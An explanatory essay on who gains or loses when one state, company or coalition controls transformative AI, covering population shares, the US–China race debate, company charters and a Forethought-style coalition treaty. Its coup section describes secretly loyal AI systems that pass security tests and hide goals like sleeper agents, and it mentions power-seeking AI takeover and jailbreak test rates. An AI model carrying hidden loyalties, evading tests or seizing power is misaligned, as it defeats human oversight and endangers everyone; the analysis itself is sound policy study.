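# What happens to everyone else when one country or company controls transformative AI

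## Who the outsiders are and what they stand to gain or lose

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. If people build it and manage to keep it under human control, the most powerful systems will follow instructions from particular people, who might run one state, one company or a coalition of states. The controller is that state, company or coalition. Outsiders are people who are not citizens, owners or members of the controller, and so have no formal say in what it does. Unless all states share control, most of humanity will be outsiders.

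In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Tomás B. asked how a foreigner would fare under an AI loyal to the United States or Chinese government, in a future that AI might have made very strange. He is a citizen of neither country. Many of the replies compared how the two governments treat their own people, including on wages, censorship and the repression in Xinjiang. That is relevant evidence about each government's character, but it answers a slightly different question, because a government can look after its citizens and care very little about foreigners.

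### From AGI to lock-in

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work that people do. One such system could both keep a hospital's accounts and design its new wing. "Transformative" is a looser term, because AI could upend an economy without matching people at everything. Factory machines couldn't do everything people do, yet *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, credits them with moving power from landowners to capitalists and towards the industrialising countries.

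Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, including diplomacy and weapons design. It might come soon after AGI. AI that does AI research produces better AI, which then does better research, and if this loop runs fast enough, the result is a rapid rise in ability called an intelligence explosion. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company named Apex AI builds a system in 2029 that does AI research as well as human scientists, and its competitors, some of them Chinese, start their own intelligence explosions within months. The US government responds by putting all American AI development under a single classified council of officials and executives. By 2035 the American economy has tripled and other nations have stagnated. The council's many powers include deciding which countries receive AI assistance, the detail that matters most to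 people in those other nations.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all other actors combined. *AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, suggests that the first project to reach superintelligence might use such a lead to disarm every other military power without bloodshed, or might use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from building a rival system. Forethought calls these possibilities speculative, but takes seriously the idea that such a project could become a de facto world government.

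Lock-in occurs when the people living under an arrangement of power or values can no longer undo it. Stead and Hobbs explain in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* why this has been so hard to achieve. Rulers have needed generals, spies and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, as well as ordinary people to serve as workers, buyers and soldiers. Their rule has also ended when they died. A ruler whose army and tax office consist of loyal AI systems does not have to fear a mutiny or general strike, and the values built into those systems could outlast him.

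Any step in this sequence might not happen. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that an intelligence explosion might never start, or might slow down and let those behind catch up. Forethought lists "not much" as one possible result of building AGI, in which bottlenecks slow progress and existing governments cope. Outsiders have the most at stake if the sequence ends in lock-in, but they would have a good deal at stake well before that. An AI that did most of the world's office work, and nothing more, would wreck some countries' exports.

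### The assumption that the AI obeys

All of this assumes that the AI does what its controller wants, which nobody can guarantee. Forethought makes its case on the condition that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) is achievable, and it lists takeover by misaligned AI as a separate possibility. 80,000 Hours ranks takeover by power-seeking AI as its top problem, and notes that some of the mechanisms that would let an AI seize power would also help the humans who control an AI do the same. Tomás B. grants the assumption only for the sake of argument and expects things to go badly.

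This section assumes that the builders of a superintelligence can steer it, because the question of who holds control makes little sense otherwise. If they can't, it hardly matters which country they come from, as someone replying to Tomás B. observed. Citizens of the leading state and farmers on the other side of the world would face the same danger, although only the citizens would have had any chance to vote on taking the risk.

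The state or company that controls the AI is made up of many people, and somebody inside has to write the AI's instructions. Many who count themselves as insiders could therefore turn out to be outsiders. Forethought expects a privately built AGI to follow, by default, either the chief executive or the company's governance rules, and worries that a chief executive could outwit the board or ignore it. 80,000 Hours describes secret loyalties, in which a few insiders train a system to serve them while it appears to serve everyone.

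### Counting the people outside

The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world's population at about 8.2 billion in July 2026 and that of the United States at 342.6 million. Chamie's *Planet Earth’s Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026) gives a world total of 8.3 billion, which would change each percentage below by less than half a point. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) reports a population of 1,404.89 million at the end of 2025.

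| Controller | People inside | Share of humanity outside |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 343 million | 96% |
| China | 1.40 billion | 83% |
| United States and China jointly | 1.75 billion | 79% |
| Every electoral democracy | a little over 2 billion | about 75% |
| Rich democracies only | 1 billion (assumed) | 88% |
| One company's American shareholders | at most 212 million | at least 97% |
| One company's staff | 8,000 | 99.9999% |

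The figure for electoral democracies comes from 80,000 Hours and depends heavily on who classifies the countries, since counting or excluding India alone changes it by more than a billion people. It is also an upper bound for any coalition of democracies, because a real one would surely leave some of them out. The one billion for rich democracies is a round guess, about three times the population of the United States. A rough guess is enough here, because the share outside would still be 85 percent if the true number were 1.2 billion.

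The shareholder row is deliberately generous. Gallup's *What Percentage of Americans Own Stock?* (2025) found that 62 percent of Americans own stock, including through funds and retirement accounts. The row's figure of 212 million comes from applying that percentage to the whole population, including children, and counting all of them as shareholders in the same AI company. Foreign shareholders would add to the total, but people who hold stock through a pension fund seldom get a vote. OpenAI is a fair example for staff. It had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026). Eight thousand people are about one in a million of the world's population.

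Formal control can be narrower still. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its voting rules in October 2026 when it filed to sell shares to the public. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company formed by seven co-founders would hold a single share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters. A majority of the seven decides how that share votes, so any four are enough, as Wise (2026) worked out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Ordinary buyers get one vote per share and cannot outvote the founders. The founders' power is limited, however, because a separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects and removes most of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance stockholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Those people presumably include outsiders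 in Lagos or Lima, who have no means of replacing the board.

The rows for states have the opposite weakness, because they overstate the number of insiders. The American figure includes children and foreign residents. The Chinese figure counts 1.4 billion people as insiders, although China does not hold free and fair national elections. People are represented when they have a formal way to influence and remove those who decide for them. By that standard, a Chinese controller would leave out nearly everybody, including most Chinese citizens.

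About 96 percent of humanity already has no vote in American elections, and the world gets by. But outsiders today have other kinds of influence. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as one percent, so even the strongest actors need foreign suppliers, customers and allies. A country whose people have no vote in American elections can still raise a tariff or buy from someone else. Transformative AI threatens that kind of influence, because a controller with enough AI labour of its own needs less of what outsiders sell. Outsiders' lack of a vote would then matter much more, even though their share of humanity would be the same.

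### Four things an outsider could lack

"Disempowerment" can mean several different losses for outsiders. They could lack a vote, meaning representation in the body that controls the AI. They could lack a share of the gains, in money, medicine or access to the systems themselves. They could lack protection from harm, whether from a deliberate attack or an accident in somebody else's laboratory. They could also have no way out, with no second supplier, no chance to emigrate or build a rival system, and no later date for renegotiating the terms.

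Stead and Hobbs use similar categories. Their political, economic and coercive disempowerment correspond fairly well to the lack of a vote, a share and protection, and they treat entrenchment, the loss of a way out, as a separate component. They also add an epistemic kind, in which whoever controls the flow of information shapes what people know and believe. This worsens all the others, because people who learn about their situation from the controller's own AI may never find out that they have a bad deal.

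Lomara is an invented country of 20 million people who earn their living mostly by sewing clothes and answering telephones for foreign firms. A foreign controller acquires AGI. Its systems take over the telephone work for almost nothing, and a few years later its robots make cheaper shirts. Lomara's government signs an agreement with the controller that gives clinics free diagnostic AI, schools free tutors, and the treasury a yearly payment larger than the lost export earnings. Most Lomarans live longer and more comfortably than their parents did.

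Lomara has a share of the gains, perhaps a large one, but no vote, since no Lomaran sits on the council that directs the AI. It is only partly protected. The controller has promised in a treaty not to attack, but the treaty does not cover an engineered virus that escapes from an automated laboratory, and Lomara could not enforce it anyway. Lomara's options for leaving the arrangement disappear so gradually that no single change prompts an objection. After fifteen years, the country has few doctors who can diagnose an illness without the system, no other supplier offers anything comparable, and the controller admits hardly any migrants. If the controller's new leaders then halve the payment or ask for a naval base, Lomara will probably accept.

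Suppose a world assembly controls the AI and allocates votes by population. Lomara would hold about a quarter of one percent of the votes. It would have real representation but could still lose every vote it cared about, including the one on how to divide the money. Alternatively, Lomara might refuse the original agreement and go on training its own doctors. It would keep its way out, but it would stay poor and have little else. A country that can leave has something to bargain with, so losing that option tends to put the other three goods at risk, even if they looked secure when it signed.

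### Who should hold control, and what the choice depends on

Proposals about who should control transformative AI fall into three groups. The first would leave control with a single leading state or company, on the grounds that a capable and reasonably decent front-runner is safer than a scramble or a worse winner. The second would spread control over a limited group. This could be a coalition of democracies, perhaps with votes based on investment, as in Intelsat, the satellite body founded in 1964. It could also be shareholders across the world, as in open global investment, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's plan for companies with very widely held shares to build AGI. The third and most inclusive group would give control to all states together, so that every country has at least some formal say.

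These proposals differ in which of the four goods they offer. Forethought, for instance, leans towards a coalition of democracies if the first AGI project is likely to end up governing the world. Countries outside the coalition would get major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty, so they would have a share and some protection but no vote. The founding arrangement would also expire after a set number of years, which would give at least the members a way out.

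Whether an outsider should accept such an offer depends on five points on which the proposals' defenders disagree. The first is whether one group's control would last and how far it would reach. Exclusion would be a nuisance if the lead faded within a few years, but could be the most important fact about a person's life if the lead were permanent. The second is how much the controllers would care about outsiders, since they could be far richer than any government is now and generosity might cost them little. The third is whether the benefits would reach the people who need them, since even a generous controller might distribute them badly or attach conditions. The fourth is the risks from the project, including war and accidents, which outsiders would bear without having agreed to them. Finally, the defenders disagree, more on principle than on prediction, about whether people whom a controller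 treats well, reliably and permanently, have still lost something important if they can never vote it out.

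## The case for control by one leading state or company

Supporters of leaving control with one leading state or company argue that someone will build transformative AI first and may gain a lasting advantage by doing so. They believe a free society would use that advantage better than a dictatorship would, and that if the free society shares control before its lead is safe, it will slow itself down or hand the technology to the dictatorship. In practice, the argument is about the United States and China, the only countries with well-funded companies close to the frontier of AI capability.

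### The argument as its holders make it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and widely read version of the argument in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He predicted that China's rulers would realise what AGI could do, and he thought the survival of the free world depended on the outcome of the race. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, he called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy to beat China. The same year, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote of an "entente" of allied countries that would build AI fast and keep the best chips from their rivals. Under his plan, authoritarian countries could become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits, or else face an army with better AI.

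In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) argues that coming second could be very dangerous, because an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into one that nobody can close. Nuclear weapons might not protect the country that fell behind, because a powerful enough AI might find its submarines or attack the satellites that warn of a launch. A takeover through propaganda and surveillance might never offer an obvious moment to retaliate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Amodei imagines a data centre with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, 10 million of them working on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, and so on. He suggests that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

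The argument favors a free society as the leader because AI would let a dictator watch and punish a whole population without human enforcers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites Xinjiang, where state security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data for repression. It also cites the Chinese Communist Party's export of such tools to other autocrats. Anthropic expects the political systems that produce the best AI to shape the rules for everyone else.

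Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, partly for the sake of safety. In a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A country with a lead of a year or two has time to be careful. On this view, anyone who helps China catch up makes the whole world less safe. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a coalition of democracies to lead, but most of the leading companies are American, so his argument mainly supports American leadership.

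### What officials and companies say about the race

American officials tend to be blunter. The government's AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance in AI". David Sacks, as the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. In its comments to the government on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal.

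Amodei and Sacks disagree about what the race is for. Amodei would deny China advanced chips because he thinks something like AGI is near and whoever gets it first may stay ahead. Sacks would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own chips, and his White House colleague Sriram Krishnan has dismissed imminent AGI as a distraction. Sacks treats the rest of the world mainly as a market for American technology, which offers no particular protection to outsiders who fear dictators.

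The companies also benefit from the argument. Transformer recounts how they have used it to win defence contracts and to fight a Californian bill on safety testing. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The argument could still be correct despite the companies' self-interest, but China's own plans are a more serious problem for it. China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread applications through industry and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan that Beijing released in March 2026 only promises to "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, as a state-led push for AGI would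 require.

If that picture is right, somebody will still be first, but the leader has less reason to hurry. That could change, since several Chinese chief executives, including DeepSeek's, say they want to build AGI, and a government can change its plans after one alarming demonstration. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) concedes that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a slight edge in models would lead to military domination when factories, energy and allies also matter.

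### Would caution or sharing cost the leader its lead?

By September 2026, Amodei himself wanted the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) still warned that not building AI could put it in the hands of authoritarian powers, but he had come to fear that AI's ability to build its own successors would grow faster than people's ability to control it. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Within days, critics used his long-standing warning about authoritarian powers against him. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with President Trump, who had posted throughout that week about who would win.

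The available figures support Amodei. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that the free world should develop transformative AI first and estimates how much safety rules would reduce America's lead. America had about ten times China's computing power, giving it a lead of one or two years. The safety laws then under discussion would add about 1 percent to the cost of training a model, and the next round perhaps another 1 percent. With both added, an American company could train a model 9.8 times the size of China's biggest, instead of 10 times.

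Chip sales matter far more. The same post cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips to China, the ratio would fall to about two to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the ratio at nine to one in October 2026 and concluded that America could probably risk slowing down. Parrack argues that chips become more useful as AI improves, because they run the AI systems that do research and other work. The conclusion would be weaker if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips and American companies could not.

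None of these figures measures how much the leader would lose by sharing control. Selling chips to a rival makes the rival stronger, but giving outsiders such as Kenya or Brazil the vote they now lack on how the leader uses its AI transfers no chips. A vote could still slow decisions down, and involving more governments would give spies more opportunities. Nobody in this debate has estimated how large these effects would be. There is therefore good evidence that sharing chips would lose the leader the race, but very little that giving outsiders a vote would.

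### Better for whom?

In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B., a citizen of neither America nor China, asked why he should want America to lead if one of the two is going to. Several people who replied pointed to America's institutions. In their view, American courts, voters and journalists can restrain a government in ways that Chinese ones mostly can't, and would get in the way of anyone who tried to seize power with an early AGI. They also thought the world would be likelier to hear about accidents and near misses if America led, and that elections would give the country a couple of chances to change direction before anything became permanent. One person asked where China's equivalents were of METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, or of the employees who have resigned from OpenAI over safety. Another answered that China does have a debate about AI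 safety, which sometimes extends to human extinction, but that it is much less prominent.

Others replied that America restrains itself only at home, citing the people its wars have killed and the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay. One non-American said it wasn't clear that President Trump cared more about the citizens of the world than China's leaders did. Someone else observed that people who call Chinese AGI worse rarely say for whom it would be worse. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei's January essay, makes the same point. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. The reply argues that autocracy describes how a state treats people at home, so foreigners should ask whether a state is aggressive abroad.

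Domestic repression is relevant to outsiders because a government that mistreats people who cannot resist it gives foreigners some idea of what to expect once they can't resist it either. China's threats against Taiwan and its broken promises to Hong Kong also came up in the LessWrong thread. On the American side, the most encouraging precedent is that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and didn't use them to rule the world.

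Amodei's safeguards show how easily a democratic argument can leave foreigners out. *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, since there is "no justification for their use against Americans", but accepts that there is a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries. He would also stop the government from buying bulk data about Americans. He wants other members of his coalition to adopt similar protections for their own people, and hopes that cooperation will bring AI's benefits to developing countries. But none of the rules about drones would protect a Lomaran from an American drone.

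| Argument for an American lead | For citizens | For outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Voters can replace the government | Holds while elections stay free | Holds only when Americans happen to choose leaders who treat foreigners better |
| Courts and a constitution limit the state | Holds | Mostly fails, since few of the limits govern what the state does abroad |
| A free press exposes accidents and abuses | Holds | Holds in large part, because a warning is useful anywhere |
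| More people work on AI safety | Holds | Holds, because an AI that escapes control endangers everyone |
| Americans have family roots across the world | Adds little | Holds unevenly, and best for countries with many emigrants in America |
| Americans think their values apply to everyone | Adds little | Cuts both ways, since foreigners count for more but may face more interference |
| China sells tools of repression to other autocrats | Adds little | Holds, above all for people whose rulers would buy them |

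People on LessWrong disagreed about the second-to-last row. Some thought America's belief in universal rights would make its AI care about everyone. One worried that the same belief made it more likely that a single power would dominate the world, because a Chinese government might be content to let foreigners keep customs it considered inferior, while an American one might feel obliged to correct them.

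Safety is the strongest argument that holds for everybody, but the evidence for it is mixed. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. A LessWrong user cited an earlier Cisco test with a much smaller gap, in which DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts, Meta's Llama 3.1 failed to block 96 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-4o failed to block 86 percent. These tests measure whether models will help criminals and terrorists, so they are weak evidence about which country would keep control of a superintelligence.

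One argument for China taking the lead is that its government may be more likely to shut down an AI system that stops obeying. Autocrats fear any rival source of power, and a superintelligence would be the most formidable rival they had ever faced. The Communist Party also keeps a close hold on its companies, which gives it the means to act, whereas an American government might leave the decision to a private company until it was too late. The more autocratic one thinks the party is, the stronger this argument becomes. But a state that punishes people for reporting bad news may not learn of the problem in time. A Chinese engineer who notices something alarming has to find an official willing to listen, without the American engineer's option of going to the press.

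Even if the argument is sound, outsiders get only part of the protection they need. A party that keeps its AI under tight control has a very obedient tool, and outsiders would then depend on what that party wanted. Whether they should accept this depends on how likely they think it is that an AI will escape human control altogether. Someone who thinks this very likely might reasonably prefer the government that is more suspicious of AI.

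The size of any American advantage also matters. One commenter supposed, for illustration, that American AI carried a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and Chinese AI 22 percent. If racing raised the American risk by ten points, to 25 percent, everyone would be worse off than if China had won at the original odds. An American advantage is therefore not always a reason to race. On the evidence here, an outsider has some reason to prefer an American lead, mainly because of American openness and safety research, but not enough to justify much extra danger to secure it.

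### If a company holds control

A company might control transformative AI before any government does. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the roughly $3.3 billion that Washington invested in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. Segal warns that AI companies could cut a weaker state off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over tax. A country whose clinics run on one company's AI would find that threat hard to resist.

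The leading companies have promised to do better than this. OpenAI's 2018 charter says that the company's primary duty is to humanity and that AGI should benefit everyone. It commits OpenAI to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, and to stop competing with and start helping any careful, like-minded project that comes close to AGI first. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, instructs Claude to refuse to help any group seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic. Unlike most national constitutions, both documents make promises to outsiders.

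A shopkeeper in Lagos has no vote at OpenAI and no contract that would let them enforce its charter. OpenAI's board interprets the charter, and the officials best placed to challenge the board are the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who answer to Americans and supervise the non-profit foundation that controls the company. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the directors, and Amodei has said that the industry should look for mechanisms that go further. Anthropic's constitution has one advantage over a charter, because a model with the right training might refuse an improper order without waiting for a court. But Anthropic writes the constitution and can change it. The constitution applies to the models on general release, so a special model for internal or government use could follow different rules.

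Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving these decisions to the industry. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. Amodei partly addresses this objection by writing that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments, and that each will need checks on its power.

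The government might not leave the choice to the company. One person who replied to Tomás B. argued that if a private firm had invented the nuclear bomb, it would have had no say in how the bomb was used. A state would have strong reasons to step in before a firm on its territory could overpower its army, and until then it would still have the army, the courts and the power to tax. Someone else in the thread thought the Trump administration lacked the ability to run an AGI project and that company leaders would stay in charge. A very fast jump in AI ability would make that more likely, because officials might not understand what a company had until it was too late to take it.

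A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026, over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, offers some evidence for both views. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Segal reads as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other firms. At the time, the armed forces were using Claude in operations in Iran, so the government could hurt the company but still relied on it.

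If a government won control of OpenAI, it would inherit the company's computers and staff but would have no obvious obligation to honour its charter, which promised to benefit humanity. Outsiders would lose whatever assurance that promise had given them. A company's promise is therefore most reliable before governments take the technology seriously, when outsiders have the least need of it.

### How a small group could take over the controlling state

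The democratic case depends on the leading state staying democratic. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of that state. They have in mind systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of such a system.

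The most open way to seize power is through the military chain of command. Suppose a crisis with a rival makes the army rush to replace soldiers with robots. The president insists, as commander-in-chief, that the robots obey presidential orders. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. The president later gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out where human soldiers might have refused. If people then go on strike in protest, AI workers can do their jobs.

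A chief executive could work in secret instead. After replacing most of the company's engineers with obedient AI systems, the executive orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to one person. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, and the army eventually buys military systems that those successors designed. The military systems pass their security tests and behave normally until the coup. No human except the executive has to know. Forethought points out that researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they get a chance to act on them, but only as demonstrations.

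Exclusive access to the best AI would help with either plan. A small group could use it to find weaknesses in a constitution, design weapons without human staff who might reveal the plan, or hack into robots that the army already owns. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening, so the group wouldn't need to control the whole army.

All of this requires AI well beyond what existed when Forethought published its analysis, and the first two routes also require governments and armies to depend on it. Companies can take sensible precautions, such as training models to refuse to help with coups and letting independent auditors look for hidden loyalties. Armies can buy from several suppliers and make sure no single person commands enough AI systems to take over. Forethought thinks such measures could make the danger very small, but admits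 that a powerful leader might remove many of them on the way to a coup.

After a successful coup, ordinary Americans would, like foreigners, have no vote and no way to remove the people in charge. They might well be worse off than some foreigners, since they would live closest to the new rulers' robots. Foreigners would suffer too if the US had a commanding lead, because the plotters could go on to control the rest of the world, perhaps indefinitely. A lead big enough to deter China would therefore also give people more reason to seize the US government.

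A country could reduce the danger by spreading its lead over several companies, each with its own models and inspectors. It would stay ahead without any one office controlling everything. Forethought advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce some other risk. The people who most fear China's progress are the most likely to decide that such a project is needed.

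## The case for a coalition of democracies or a worldwide body of shareholders

An American president or chief executive would find it harder to seize power through AI if other governments shared control of it, which is one reason to give control to a coalition of democracies. The philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, his colleague at Forethought, have proposed such a coalition, with voting rules adapted from the satellite organisation Intelsat. Nick Bostrom would instead let people all over the world buy shares in the companies that build AGI. All three admit that their plans would leave most of humanity with little or no say, but defend them as about the widest sharing of control that the United States might accept.

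### How Intelsat shared control

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global network alone. It chose to build one with other countries, mainly to win over the developing world during the Cold War. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964. American officials had decided early on to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks, partly because they expected those countries to favour one vote per nation.

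Each member's votes depended on its use of the system, which the negotiators first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 percent. Its share would fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5 percent, so nothing could pass without it. On fourteen kinds of important decision, however, it needed another 12.5 percent of the votes, which meant winning over some Europeans. If 60 days passed without agreement on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

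The allies accepted American dominance of Intelsat in return for a promise to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969, the year Intelsat achieved global coverage, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the United States used the system, and ended management by COMSAT, an American company.

The United States kept its promise, but it gave up influence it expected to lose anyway, because everyone thought its technological lead would shrink. With AGI, the lead might grow. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control in that case. A country that had gained a decisive strategic advantage in the meantime would have little reason to accept a 40 percent cap.

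Intelsat's later history is also a warning for outsiders. Its rules barred price discrimination, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries paid less too. But rich members came to dislike this, and after the Cold War the United States had less need for other countries' goodwill. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### The plan for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty in plain English. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. These nine countries have about 760 million people, or 9 percent of humanity. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group so that China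 is more likely to join. Taiwan and China could both buy their way in later as ordinary members.

| Who gets the equity | Share | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally between countries and half by population | Apparently none for countries that have not joined |
| Later investors | 23%, on sale in stages | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

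Votes are proportional to equity, and a simple majority decides most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote. These include which company develops the AGI, when to deploy a model and what limits to put on the model's constitution, such as a rule against loyalty to any single country or person. According to *Lit review of some international organisations*, weighted voting spread through commodity organisations after the First World War, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank later adopted it. Forethought would also fix each country's weight so that no country could seize power by multiplying its population with digital citizens, which AGI might make possible.

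Major decisions require two-thirds of the votes, but many of the shares carry no votes. If every share counted, the United States would need all eight of its partners, or some later investors, because the founders together hold only 67 percent of the equity. If only the founders' shares counted at the start, the United States would have 52 votes out of 67, or 78 percent, and could make major decisions by itself. MacAskill's summary of the plan prevents this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, or six governments out of nine. That requirement may be the most valuable protection the allies have, but the draft treaty leaves it out.

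Other protections are physical. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have switches that could shut the data centres down. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. The project would encrypt the weights, if this proves technically feasible, and give each founder part of the key, so that nobody could unlock them without two-thirds of the founders. Cryptographers already know how to split a key so that any six of nine pieces will rebuild it and five are useless. This protection is weaker once the model is running, because the weights must be unlocked to run it and half the machines running it would be in the United States.

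Members would need the project's approval to train any other model with more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that training requires), a threshold the project could change as the technology improved. They would also have to let inspectors check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. Countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board of governors. The arrangement would be provisional, and a definitive one would have to replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

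Countries that stay outside can remain in good standing if they don't train AI above the threshold without permission or attack members. In return, they would get some of the profits, the right to buy access to models the project chooses to release, and "a fair share of newly-valuable resources". Members would also promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. A country that lost its good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

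Lomara, a country of 20 million people, could accept these terms. If about 195 countries shared the reserved 10 percent, Lomara would receive about 0.04 percent of the project's equity. It would need roughly 26 times as much for a seat on the board. Even China's free allotment of 0.9 percent would be too small, and free shares might not count as investment. The members could also vote to end Lomara's good standing without giving it a say. The interim Intelsat agreements at least required the later agreements to be open to all members of the UN's telecommunications agency. The AGI draft has no similar guarantee about who could take part in the renegotiation.

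Forethought thinks the United States might agree because the allies would share the cost, send their best researchers and give it priority for chips. The allies could also threaten to withhold the machines that advanced chip factories need, which the Dutch company ASML makes, or to start a rival project, as European countries did with Airbus to compete with Boeing. Lomara has no comparable leverage. The plan's membership therefore follows bargaining power fairly closely, and Forethought calls the result "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". MacAskill supports the plan only tentatively. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote it, because he now thinks the intelligence explosion may be milder than he expected and that ordinary commercial pressure may be enough to solve alignment.

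### Would a coalition prevent a dictatorship?

The strongest reason for an outsider to prefer nine governments to one is that a coalition may be harder to turn into a dictatorship. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the LessWrong version of Forethought's earlier note, gives a simple model in a footnote. Suppose the leader of a democracy has a 20 percent chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If one leader is in charge, the risk is 20 percent. If *n* leaders would all have to cooperate, the risk is 0.2 to the power of *n*, or 0.16 percent for four leaders.

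This calculation treats the leaders as independent, but authoritarian politics can spread from one country to another. Suppose that one time in ten, a political wave raises every leader's chance of going wrong to 60 percent, and that the chance is low enough the rest of the time to keep the average at 20 percent. The risk that all four leaders go wrong together is then about 1.3 percent, roughly eight times what it would be if they were independent. That is still far below the 20 percent risk with a single leader.

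The value of *n* is a bigger problem. The United States has 52 percent of the votes and makes ordinary decisions alone, so *n* is one for those decisions. The coalition reduces the risk only if the rules for major decisions hold and the allies are willing to use their switches against their most powerful member.

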